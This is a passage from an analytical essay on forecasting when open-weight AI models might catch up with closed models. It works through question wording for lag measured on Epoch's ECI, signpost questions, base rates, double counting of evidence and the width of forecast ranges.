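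The measured lag depends on how the question treats near-ties. If any closed model with a higher score counts as ahead, the average lag for the first half of 2026 is 205 days. It falls to 197 days if the closed model must be more than one point ahead, and to 163 days with a two-point margin. A margin is arguably fairer because the scores are uncertain, but any particular margin is arbitrary. Epoch's 5% rule avoids a fixed margin, but a judge would need the simulated scores behind the index to apply it. Comparing the published scores is the only rule that every forecaster can easily check.

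The judge should save a copy of the table on the resolution date, so that later revisions can't reopen the question. Metaculus recommends naming a fallback in case the source disappears. An older edition of the same index is a better fallback than a different index, because two indexes can give very different gaps for the same model. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, by yaroslavvb's count, and 210 days (about seven months) behind on ECI. Switching from ECI to the Artificial Analysis index would roughly halve the answer for reasons unrelated to the models.

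Metaculus lets only its own administrators resolve questions, and normally rejects any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Averaging over 181 days by hand takes longer, so the author should supply a short program or spreadsheet before the question opens, as yaroslavvb does with the code for his lag calculation. Annulment should be a last resort for cases where nobody can calculate the answer, because annulling whenever something surprising happens removes the outcomes that forecasters most needed to consider.

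### A first draft and its test

These choices lead to a draft like this:

"What will be the average ECI time lag of open-weight models from 1 January to 30 June 2027? Each day's lag is the number of days since the release of the first closed model to score higher than the best-scoring open-weight model released by that day. Scores and release dates come from Epoch AI's table."

It's worth running such a rule on past data before publishing it, both to find gaps in the wording and to see what range of answers is plausible. On the September scores, the rule gives these results:

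| Period | Average lag | Average age of the leading open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 115 days | 50 days |
| July to December 2025 | 183 days | 26 days |
| January to June 2026 | 205 days | 29 days |

The first figure is low largely because DeepSeek R1 was only 34 days behind at its release in January 2025.

The rule gives a slightly longer lag than Epoch reported. On the May scores and for Epoch's dates, 1 January to 28 May 2026, it gives 213 days, or seven months, while Epoch's strict count gave six. The same scores and dates reproduce Epoch's average gap of 8 points, so the difference probably comes from how Epoch counts the lag. It is safer to write out the arithmetic in the question, because forecasters asked only "What average lag will Epoch report?" would have to guess Epoch's method.

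The draft's wording doesn't work for July 2026. Epoch dates Kimi K3 to 16 July, when Moonshot AI launched it, but the weights weren't available yet. Moonshot put a countdown to 27 July on the model's download page, and Willison reported the release of the weights that day. Under the draft's wording, K3 became the leading open-weight model on 16 July, so the lag on 20 July was 137 days, measured from GPT-5.4 Pro. But the best model anyone could download then was GLM-5.2, which was 244 days behind.

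Under the draft, the average lag over July and August is 174 days. Counting K3 from 27 July raises it to 193. A question about whether the average is below 180 days would have resolved Yes under the draft and No under the corrected rule, solely because of an eleven-day delay in uploading K3's weights. Using the date the weights became public, even when Epoch's table has an earlier one, fixes this.

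The draft also has no rule for days when an open-weight model leads outright, and neither does Carlini's question. The data for 2025 and 2026 don't expose this omission, but the question should set the lag on those days to zero.

### The repaired question

Title: How many days will open-weight models lag behind closed models, on average, on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the first half of 2027?

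1. The answer is the mean of the daily lags from January 1, 2027 to June 30, 2027, inclusive, rounded to the nearest day. All dates and times are in UTC.
2. To find the lag on a given day, take the open-weight model with the highest general ECI score among those whose weights were public by the end of that day. Then find the earliest-released closed model with a higher score. The lag is the number of days from that model's release to the given day. If no closed model released by that day has a higher score, the lag is zero.
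3. An open-weight model is one whose complete trained parameters anyone can download without individual approval, whatever the licence. Accepting standard terms doesn't count as individual approval. The model counts from the day the files became public, even if Epoch AI's table gives an earlier date. It continues to count if the developer later removes the files.
4. A closed model is one that the public can use but whose weights aren't public. It counts from the first day on which members of the public could use it, free or for payment. A release to only some paying customers counts, but a closed beta or a release to selected organisations doesn't. If the developer later publishes the weights, the model counts as open-weight from that day.
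5. A score for a hosted model counts for the downloadable one only if the developer presents them as the same version. If the developer hasn't said, the judge follows Epoch AI's access label. If there is no label, the score counts only for the hosted model.
6. Fine-tuned models count if Epoch AI lists them separately. Systems that combine several models, or that rely on another model while answering, don't count on either side.
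7. All scores come from the general ECI table as it stands at 12:00 on September 1, 2027. The judge uses the central scores as published and ignores their error margins. Equal scores count as equal.
8. The judge saves a public copy of the table. Later revisions don't affect the answer.
9. If the table isn't available at that time, the judge uses the latest copy, from Epoch AI or a public web archive, dated between July 1 and September 1, 2027. A new method or scale doesn't matter if Epoch AI still presents the index as ECI or as its successor.
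10. Staff of the forecasting platform resolve the question. The author publishes a program for the calculation before forecasting opens. If the program and these rules disagree, the rules decide.
11. The question is annulled only if no copy of the table meets clause 7 or 9, or if the copy contains no scores for models released in 2027.

Clause 5 covers cases like Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has extra safety training that the hosted version lacks. The second condition in clause 11 is there in case Epoch stops adding models to the index but leaves the page up. The measured lag would then grow by a day every day, even if the real gap stayed the same.

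The range of possible answers should start at 0, since a lag can't be negative, and run to 400 days, with an open upper end. If no open-weight model beat K3's September score until July 2027, the average would be 392 days, so 400 covers a very bad half-year for open-weight developers. A platform that allows only yes-or-no questions could ask whether the average lag will be below 180 days. That threshold is just under the averages for the last two half-years and well above the average for early 2025, so neither answer is close to certain.

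### A question for each signpost

Parallel Forecast's guide, *Best practices for question writing*, lists "trivial pathways" and "failed parameter tuning" among the common faults of technical questions. A trivial pathway is an easy route to Yes that has nothing to do with the subject. Failed parameter tuning means setting a threshold or deadline that makes the answer nearly certain. Both mistakes are easy to make with signposts.

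For training compute, the question could be: "By December 31, 2027, will Epoch AI list an open-weight model with training compute above 1e26 FLOP, labelled Confident or Likely?" A threshold of 3e25 would be useless, because Llama 3.1 405B passed it in 2024. If the compute used in the largest open training runs grows fivefold a year from DeepSeek V4 Pro's level, it will reach 1e26 in about October 2027, just before the deadline. At 2.3-fold a year, the slower growth rate between DeepSeek's flagships, it won't reach 1e26 until early 2029. The answer would help show which growth rate is closer to the truth. Epoch AI bases its confidence labels on the width of a 90% interval, so excluding Speculative entries removes the least certain estimates.

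The question could resolve Yes trivially if xAI published the weights of Grok 3, a closed model from early 2025 that Epoch lists at 3.5e26 FLOP with the label Likely. To prevent this, the question should also require that the weights come out within twelve months of the model's first release. Missing estimates could also produce a misleading No, so the question should be annulled if Epoch gives no compute figure for any open-weight model released in 2027.

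A question about replication time should be based on a score rather than a technique, because judges may disagree about whether two developers used the same technique. A workable version is "Will an open-weight model equal the first closed model of 2027 to set a record on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, within 200 days of that model's release?" The 200-day limit is about the middle of Epoch AI's latest range of six to seven months for the lag on this hacking version of the index. The answer should come from the table 60 days after the deadline, to allow time for testing. If no closed model sets a record by June 30, 2027, the question should be annulled.

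A question about release cadence could be "Will the leading open-weight model on ECI be more than 35 days old, on average, in the first half of 2027?" The rules for the lag question can determine which model leads on each day and when its weights were released. The average age was 50 days in the first half of 2025 but under 30 in the next two half-years, so a threshold of 35 days separates a slow period from the recent norm with a little margin. If the lag grows and this question resolves No, slow releases aren't the reason.

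Staff moves are the hardest to put into a question because most never become public. DeepSeek marks departed contributors in its reports, so one could ask: "In the first technical report that DeepSeek publishes in 2027 for a new flagship model, will it mark more than 5% of research and engineering contributors as having left?" The figure in the V4 report was about 3%, so a Yes would require a noticeably higher share, and even that would be only weak evidence about parity. The question should be annulled if DeepSeek publishes no such report in 2027 or stops marking departures.

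These four questions measure different things, and Metaculus's checklist for approving questions gives a reason to state in each one what it measures. The checklist distinguishes forecasting what a source will report from forecasting the "true answer", and the second is the default unless the question's author stresses otherwise. The compute question is about what Epoch lists, but unless the question states this, an administrator might resolve it Yes based on someone else's credible estimate.

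### Precision and the question people care about

The repaired lag question should resolve cleanly, but few people care about the average lag in days on one index. They want to know whether they can replace a closed model with an open-weight one, or how soon a dangerous ability will be available to everyone. Each clause added to the question makes its result easier to agree on but moves it further from what people originally wanted to know.

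Exact criteria can also fail. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argues that it is very hard to write unambiguous criteria that also match the headline, and cites a Kalshi market in which many traders lost real money. The commenter adds that Metaculus questions also sometimes resolve on a technicality, against the fairly clear common-sense answer. But loose wording only delays the dispute. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat. By late 2021 it was still unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and an arbiter had to decide.

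*Systematizing epistemics* presents this as a choice between writing the details in advance and stating general principles along with a procedure for deciding details when they arise. For parity, writing the details in advance seems better wherever the question writer can foresee the problem, as with licences, ties and upload dates. Principles are useful for the rest. For example, the background section of the lag question could state that its purpose is to measure how long the public waits for a downloadable model as good as the best closed one. The judge would use that sentence only if the numbered rules gave no answer.

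The title should also make no stronger claim than the criteria. "Will open-weight AI catch up?" would be a bad title for the lag question, because readers who saw only the title and the forecast would misunderstand what forecasters had predicted.

For themes too broad for one precise question, Metaculus suggests writing several. A decline of the United States as a world power, for instance, becomes separate questions about GDP rankings, reserve currencies and public debt. Three companions would cover much of what the lag question misses:

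| Companion question for 2027 | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Will an open-weight model hold the highest ECI score for 30 days in a row? | Whether open-weight models actually take the lead, and for more than a moment |
| What will the average ECI score gap be in the first half of the year? | Early warning of a tie if closed developers stop releasing better models |
| In CAISI's first evaluation of an open-weight model, will it put the model more than seven months behind? | Performance on tests that include private ones |

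The last companion question matters most because public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two according to *How far behind are open models*. Seven months is a useful threshold because it lies between CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If the ECI lag fell below 100 days while CAISI still found an eight-month lag, the most likely explanation would be that open models had improved on public tests without reaching parity in general ability.

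The CAISI question also has the advantage of not relying on Epoch. If Epoch stopped publishing its index, the lag question, both ECI companions, and the questions on replication and release cadence would probably be annulled. The UK's AISI could provide another independent check for cyber tasks, although neither CAISI nor AISI publishes on a fixed schedule.

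## From indicators to a probability

A good way to start estimating a question's probability is to compare the growth rates of open-weight and closed models, because open-weight models can only catch up by improving faster than closed ones. Forecasters can then adjust the estimate using past leads, signposts and other people's forecasts.

### How fast open-weight models would have to improve

In Epoch AI's May table, the best open-weight model on 28 May 2025 was DeepSeek's updated R1, with 142.2 ECI points, and the best closed model was OpenAI's o3, with 147.3. By 20 April 2026, the leaders were Kimi K2.6, with 151.6, and GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.7. The top open-weight score rose 9.4 points in those 327 days and the top closed score rose 10.5, so the gap grew from about 5 points to about 6. The annual rates were 10.5 points for open-weight models and 11.7 for closed ones.

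Both dates favor open-weight models, because a record-setting open-weight model was released on each. The gap was 7.8 points the day before K2.6's release, and GPT-5.5 Pro returned it to 7.8 three days after. Between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and late May 2026, the gap ranged from 4.2 to 9.5 points. A one-point increase is too small to establish that open-weight models are falling behind, but these scores show no sign that they are catching up.

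The pace they would need is

open-weight pace = closed pace + gap ÷ years allowed

Open-weight models would have to gain 23 points in one year to close an 8-point gap while the closed frontier gains 15. That is 2.2 times their pace up to April. The table shows the required one-year gain for other starting gaps. Eleven points is the top of Epoch's 90% interval for the average gap in early 2026, and a closed gain of 7 points is about half the recent pace.

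| Starting gap | Closed frontier gains 7 | Closed frontier gains 15 | Closed frontier gains 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12 | 20 | 25 |
| 8 points | 15 | 23 | 28 |
| 11 points | 18 | 26 | 31 |

Later scores suggest that open-weight models are now improving faster. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives Kimi K3 a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, 7 points more than Kimi K2.5 had six months earlier. That is about 14 points a year, roughly the pace of the closed frontier. But K3's 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2, and that uncertainty alone allows a pace of 11 to 20 points a year.

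Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the ECI gap at five points on 1 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot have all released stronger models since, so that figure is probably out of date. Even to close a five-point gap in a year, open-weight models would need to gain 20 points if closed models kept gaining 15 a year.

Projected parity dates are very sensitive to the assumed rates of improvement. scaling01 estimated that Z.ai's models gain 16.2 points a year, Moonshot's 13.8 and OpenAI's 14.3. If Z.ai started 8 points behind a frontier that gains 14 points a year, it would catch up in 3.6 years. If the frontier gained 15, it would take 6.7 years. Z.ai would never catch up if the frontier gained 18.1 points a year, the rate scaling01 found for Anthropic. Anthropic's rate was 25 with Mythos Preview included, but that model's score had to be estimated.

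The pace can also change suddenly. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. A forecaster who extended the older pace for two years would have been about 14 points too low, nearly twice the usual gap between open-weight and closed models.

Based on growth rates alone, parity on ECI by the end of 2027 is unlikely. Parity would probably require either a marked slowdown by closed developers or an unusually large jump by an open-weight developer.

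### The trend line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin half-jokingly drew a trend line for how far open models lagged behind closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The line reached zero around 3 December, so the post's title predicted that a frontier open-source model would come out that day.

Raschka happened to measure the lag on that date and found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Amazon had released Ergo's weights two days earlier, but Ergo was 177 days behind. The prediction failed, as Dborin had expected.

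Unlike Dborin, Raschka used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time. The Intelligence Index has changed too much since June for a strict test of the line. But the line would have failed even on a version that suited open-weight models well. On version 4.3.2, the last before the October rebuild, K3.1 Pro scored 55 and came fourth, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

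The line required faster progress than it appeared to. GLM-5.2 was about 3.4 months behind on the index in mid-June. To close that gap six months later, open-weight models would have had to cover 9.4 months of closed progress in that time, moving more than one and a half times as fast as the closed frontier. They would also have had to sustain that speed to the end, as less and less remained to copy.

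Dborin's average over 18 datasets gave a quite different forecast, a flat lag of just under five months. The two forecasts disagree because open-weight models had improved very unevenly. On coding, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while on most other datasets it had grown moderately. In an equal average, a 13-month fall on one dataset would be cancelled out by a rise of about three weeks on each of the other 17. Progress on coding counted for much more in the headline index, because agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of its weight, as scaling01 calculated in July.

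The flat average wasn't exact, but it was the better forecast, since 93 days is closer to five months than to zero. A proper test would repeat the calculation on all 18 datasets.

The gap in points on the Intelligence Index is no easier to extrapolate. Artificial Analysis (2026) put it at about 13 points in spring 2025. A mid-2026 forecast by FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting service, gave 9, and Mozilla gave 3 for 1 September. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave 11 to 12 in early December. That estimate matches the gap just after the October rebuild and may not include Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

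| Date | Gap on the Intelligence Index | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | about 13 points | – |
| Mid-2026 | 9 | GLM-5.2 led the open-weight models |
| 1 September 2026 | 3 | Moonshot had released Kimi K3 |
| October, before K3.1 Pro | 12 | New closed models and harder tests |
| 23 October, counting K3.1 Pro | 3 | One new model |
| Early December | 11 to 12 | Rebuilt index |

These swings come partly from the models and partly from changes to the index. In a September post reproduced by The Code, Artificial Analysis said that it was adding private tests partly to prevent gaming, and that their share of the index had risen from 40% to 45%. The October rebuild raised that share to 60%. A trend that depends on developers tuning their models to public tests will probably end when the index shifts toward private ones.

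Even on a stable index, the projected date of parity depends on which model the line starts from. On the Progress Index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind closed models at release in July 2024, DeepSeek R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days and K3.1 Pro 64. A line from R1 to K3.1 Pro reaches zero in the summer of 2028, but one that starts from Llama 3.1 reaches it in 2047.

scaling01 ran into the same difficulty when comparing Chinese with American models. Curves fitted to the Intelligence Index had Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027, but on ECI the same method gave no crossover at all. Whenever a projection of parity depends this much on the index, it is safer to treat the date as a property of that index and to put little weight on it in a question about another one.

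### Will an open-weight model lead for a quarter of 2027?

FutureSearch forecasts a 13% chance that an open-weight model will be the single best model on a major combined leaderboard for at least 25% of the days in 2027. It starts with a 35% to 45% chance that one leads at all, then allows for the difficulty of leading for 91 days in total, with tied days counting half. It gives no separate probability for this second step, but if the chance of leading at all is 40%, the chance of then leading for long enough must be about one in three.

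(A quarter of 365 days is 91.25, so 91 days would fall just short. The difference would matter only in a very close case.)

The chance of ever leading can be checked against past leads. The top model on ECI changed 17 times between early 2024 and mid-2026, about seven times a year, and the new leader was never open-weight. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After *n* failures, it puts the chance of at least one success in the next *m* attempts at

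*m* ÷ (*n* + *m* + 1) = 7 ÷ (17 + 7 + 1) = 28%

This is lower than FutureSearch's range, even though the rule tends to give fairly high estimates because it starts by assuming that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Epoch AI also found that American developers had made every leading model on ECI since 2023, and that Chinese models had never been less than four months behind. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so if one of them took the lead, it would end both the American lead and the closed-model lead.

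Two facts support going above 28%, though. The question covers "a major" leaderboard, so open-weight models have several chances. In October, K3.1 Pro also came within three points of the top score on one of these leaderboards. An estimate of 35% to 45% is therefore defensible, if a little high.

The chance of keeping the lead looks lower than one in three. Epoch AI found that only GPT-4 and o1 had led ECI for more than three months. That is two of 17 completed leads, or 12%. A lead that begins after 1 October 2027 would come too late to count, which reduces the chance to about 9%. With a 40% chance of leading at all, the chance of both taking and keeping the lead would be only 4%.

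But the days don't have to be consecutive. If different open-weight models can contribute to the total, two ordinary leads of seven weeks each would be enough. Suppose 2027 has seven leads of equal length, and each has the same chance of going to an open-weight model. If the chance of at least one open-weight lead is 40%, each lead has a 7% chance of going to an open-weight model, and the chance of two or more open-weight leads is 8%.

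This calculation treats the leads as independent, which they probably aren't. If closed developers paused for most of the year, or if Google published the weights of its best model, open-weight models might well take several leads in a row. We can include this by adding some chance that 2027 is a year of real parity, in which each lead is equally likely to go to either side:

| Assumption | Chance of leading at all | Chance of leading long enough, given a lead | Answer |
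|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 35–45% | about 33% (implied) | 13% |
| One model has to lead for the whole time | 40% | 9% | 4% |
| Several models' leads add up, independently, with Laplace's 28% | 28% | 14% | 4% |
| Several models' leads add up, independently | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Same, with a 10% chance of real parity | 40% | 36% | 14% |
| Same, with a 20% chance of real parity | 40% | 53% | 21% |

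A forecaster who assumed about a one-in-ten chance of real parity in 2027 would thus get a probability close to FutureSearch's 13%. That assumption affects the answer more than the exact chance of a brief lead does, so someone who disagrees with the 13% would probably do best to dispute it first.

FutureSearch made its forecast when the gap on the Intelligence Index was 9 points. The gap is now 11 or 12 points, and the index relies more on private tests. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models in ten days of November, all closed. For a question settled by the Intelligence Index alone, about 8% seems more reasonable in December 2026. If any of several leaderboards could settle it, 13% is still a fair estimate.

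### What the four signposts indicate

The table below gives the latest reading of each signpost. The last two columns are rough judgements, since nobody has measured how early or how reliably any signpost moves.

| Signpost | Latest reading | Parity more likely if | Parity less likely if | How early it moves | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Kimi K3 probably used 1e25 to 2e25 FLOP, against 6.6e25 for GPT-5 in 2025 | An open run reaches 6.6e25 by early 2027 | Open runs are still at 1e25 to 2e25 in mid-2027 | 6 to 12 months | Low to moderate, as it misses much of post-training |
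| Replication time | About 5 to 6 months for agents, while closed developers release about three models | Open-weight models match a new skill before the next closed leader appears | Several new skills take longer to match | Up to 6 months | Moderate, but with few cases |
| Release cadence | K3.1 Pro was 29 days old on 3 December, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights | Developers publish the weights of their flagships at launch | Several developers withhold flagships or delay the weights by months | Days to 3 months | Good for near deadlines, poor for distant ones |
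| Movement of researchers | DeepSeek marked about 3% of its V4 contributors as departed | Experienced teams join developers that publish their best weights | Several leaders leave one team and it then misses a release | Perhaps 6 to 18 months | Very low |

The compute signpost missed K3.1 Pro, the biggest open-weight advance of the autumn. According to IT之家, Moonshot kept K3 as the base and added large-scale reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields. A forecaster waiting for a larger pre-training run would therefore have had no warning. The new model scored 11 points higher than K3 on the Intelligence Index and 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 13%.

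### Double counting and conflicting signs

Indicators often move together because they have a common cause. In late November, EconoTimes reported that American limits on advanced computing could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 from November into 2027 and stretch the interval between Moonshot's releases from six months to twelve or more. If that happens, forecasters will see less training compute, then fewer releases, then a longer lag behind closed models. All three would result from the same chip shortage, so they would not be independent pieces of bad news for open-weight models.

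The error can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance (odds of 2 to 3) that an open-weight model will lead at some point in 2027, and judges each of the three signs to be 1.5 times as likely if none will. If she divides the odds by 1.5 three times, her forecast falls to 16%. If she treats the signs as one piece of evidence and divides only once, it falls to 31%.

The starting estimate can also cause double counting. Today's gap already reflects the chips, staff and techniques that open-weight developers have had until now. A forecaster who starts from that gap and then lowers the probability of parity because Chinese developers have few chips counts the same shortage twice. The forecast should move only if the shortage changes, for example because limits on chips tighten.

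Indicators can also conflict, as they did in the autumn of 2026. K3.1 Pro had the shortest lag at release of any model Raschka lists, but Alibaba withheld its new flagship and the chip supply seemed to be getting worse. These indicators bear on different dates, so they conflict less than they appear to. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro with chips and people it already had, whereas tighter chip limits would mainly affect the models of 2027. Forecasters can reasonably rely mostly on expected releases for a question that closes in March, and more on compute and funding for one that closes in December 2027.

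When indicators for the same date conflict, the forecast should usually change little, and it may help to look for evidence that would settle the conflict. EconoTimes also reported on a document, attributed to DeepSeek, that sorts new models into three tiers by comparing them with the strongest open-weight model and the closed frontier. Models in one tier could be published with their weights under certain conditions. If the document is genuine, forecasters might learn from it in advance whether DeepSeek would publish a model that reached the frontier.

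The main reason for caution is the indicators' short history. The record starts in 2023, and if an indicator takes around nine months to affect the gap, there has been time for only about five separate tests of each. An indicator no better than a coin flip would have a 19% chance of being right in at least four of five tests. With four such indicators, there is a 56% chance that at least one would do that well. So even an indicator that seemed to predict the gap well since 2023 wouldn't deserve much trust yet, and none has a record that good.

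### Lambert's bets and the case against them

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, published a list of bets in mid-2026. He expects American closed developers to "clearly draw ahead", although he admits he was surprised that their compute advantage hadn't already widened the gap. His main reasons are that he expects Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble raising funds, and that he thinks closed developers can improve their models by learning from people who use their coding agents at work. He doesn't think limits on distillation will decide the outcome.

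Lambert also expects open-weight models to keep pace on well-established benchmarks. He predicts a gap in work that is varied and hard to score, such as assisting an office worker who has a new problem every hour. This makes his view hard to test, because the gap might not appear on the indexes used to resolve most forecasting questions.

The evidence on that kind of work is mixed so far. K3.1 Pro ranked 13th on Arena's agent leaderboard, which measures how models perform in real users' sessions, but fourth on the Intelligence Index before the rebuild. That difference supports Lambert. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks, Mozilla found that Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points, enough to win about 63% of comparisons. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 led K3.1 Pro by 20 points on a newer version of the test, enough to win about 53%. The smaller gap counts against Lambert, unless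 the skill turns out to be specific to the test.

His bet on funding is still open, because difficulties that begin in late 2026 might not affect the models until the autumn of 2027. Mistral's large funding round in September and DeepSeek's share options aren't what he predicted, but Mistral isn't Chinese and DeepSeek is only one company.

Cloutier and colleagues are more optimistic about open-weight models. They found that the time these models take to catch up had halved. If it halved again in the next era, it would fall from 4.8 months to 2.4, or from six to three if one starts from GPT-5.2. But repeated halving never reaches zero, so even if they are right, their trend supports forecasting a short lag rather than an open-weight lead.

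The two views lead to different expectations for the next few months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and by Raschka's figures it scores 368 on the Progress Index, against 337 for K3.1 Pro. If an open-weight model reaches 368 by early February 2027, three months after that release, that would fit the trend that Cloutier and colleagues describe. If none has reached it by 9 May, six months after the release, Lambert's view would look better. Neither result would be decisive, since Fable 5.2 isn't the first model of a new era and Lambert doesn't expect benchmarks to capture the whole gap.

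scaling01's projection allows a similar check on ECI. It has Chinese models reaching the estimated score of Mythos Preview, 161, around 7 March 2027, with a 90% range from 28 December to 18 June. That would be eleven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about twice the lag that scaling01 measured for K3 by looking backwards.

### How wide to make the range

People who work through these calculations may trust them too much. Carlini's readers were overconfident when they gave 90% ranges for the percentage of programming contestants that an AI system would beat. At most half of those ranges could turn out to be right, although answering "0 to 100" would have guaranteed a correct range. Carlini reported this in February 2025, before the questions could be graded, so the true share of correct ranges may be lower than half.

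His result suggests a rough correction. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the answer half the time has to be 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. If a forecaster expects a six-month lag at the end of 2027 and would naturally give a range of two to ten months, making it 2.4 times as wide gives six months plus or minus almost ten. Because a lag can't be negative, the range becomes zero to about 16 months. It includes both parity and a lag longer than the 14 months that open-weight models took to match GPT-4.

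Yes-or-no questions have no equally simple correction. The best substitute is probably to calculate the probability under several sets of assumptions, as with FutureSearch's question, and compare the results. A range of 4% to 21% is a good reason not to forecast 1% after a month like November, however unlikely an open-weight lead may seem, or to raise the forecast to 50% when the next open-weight model comes within three points of the top.
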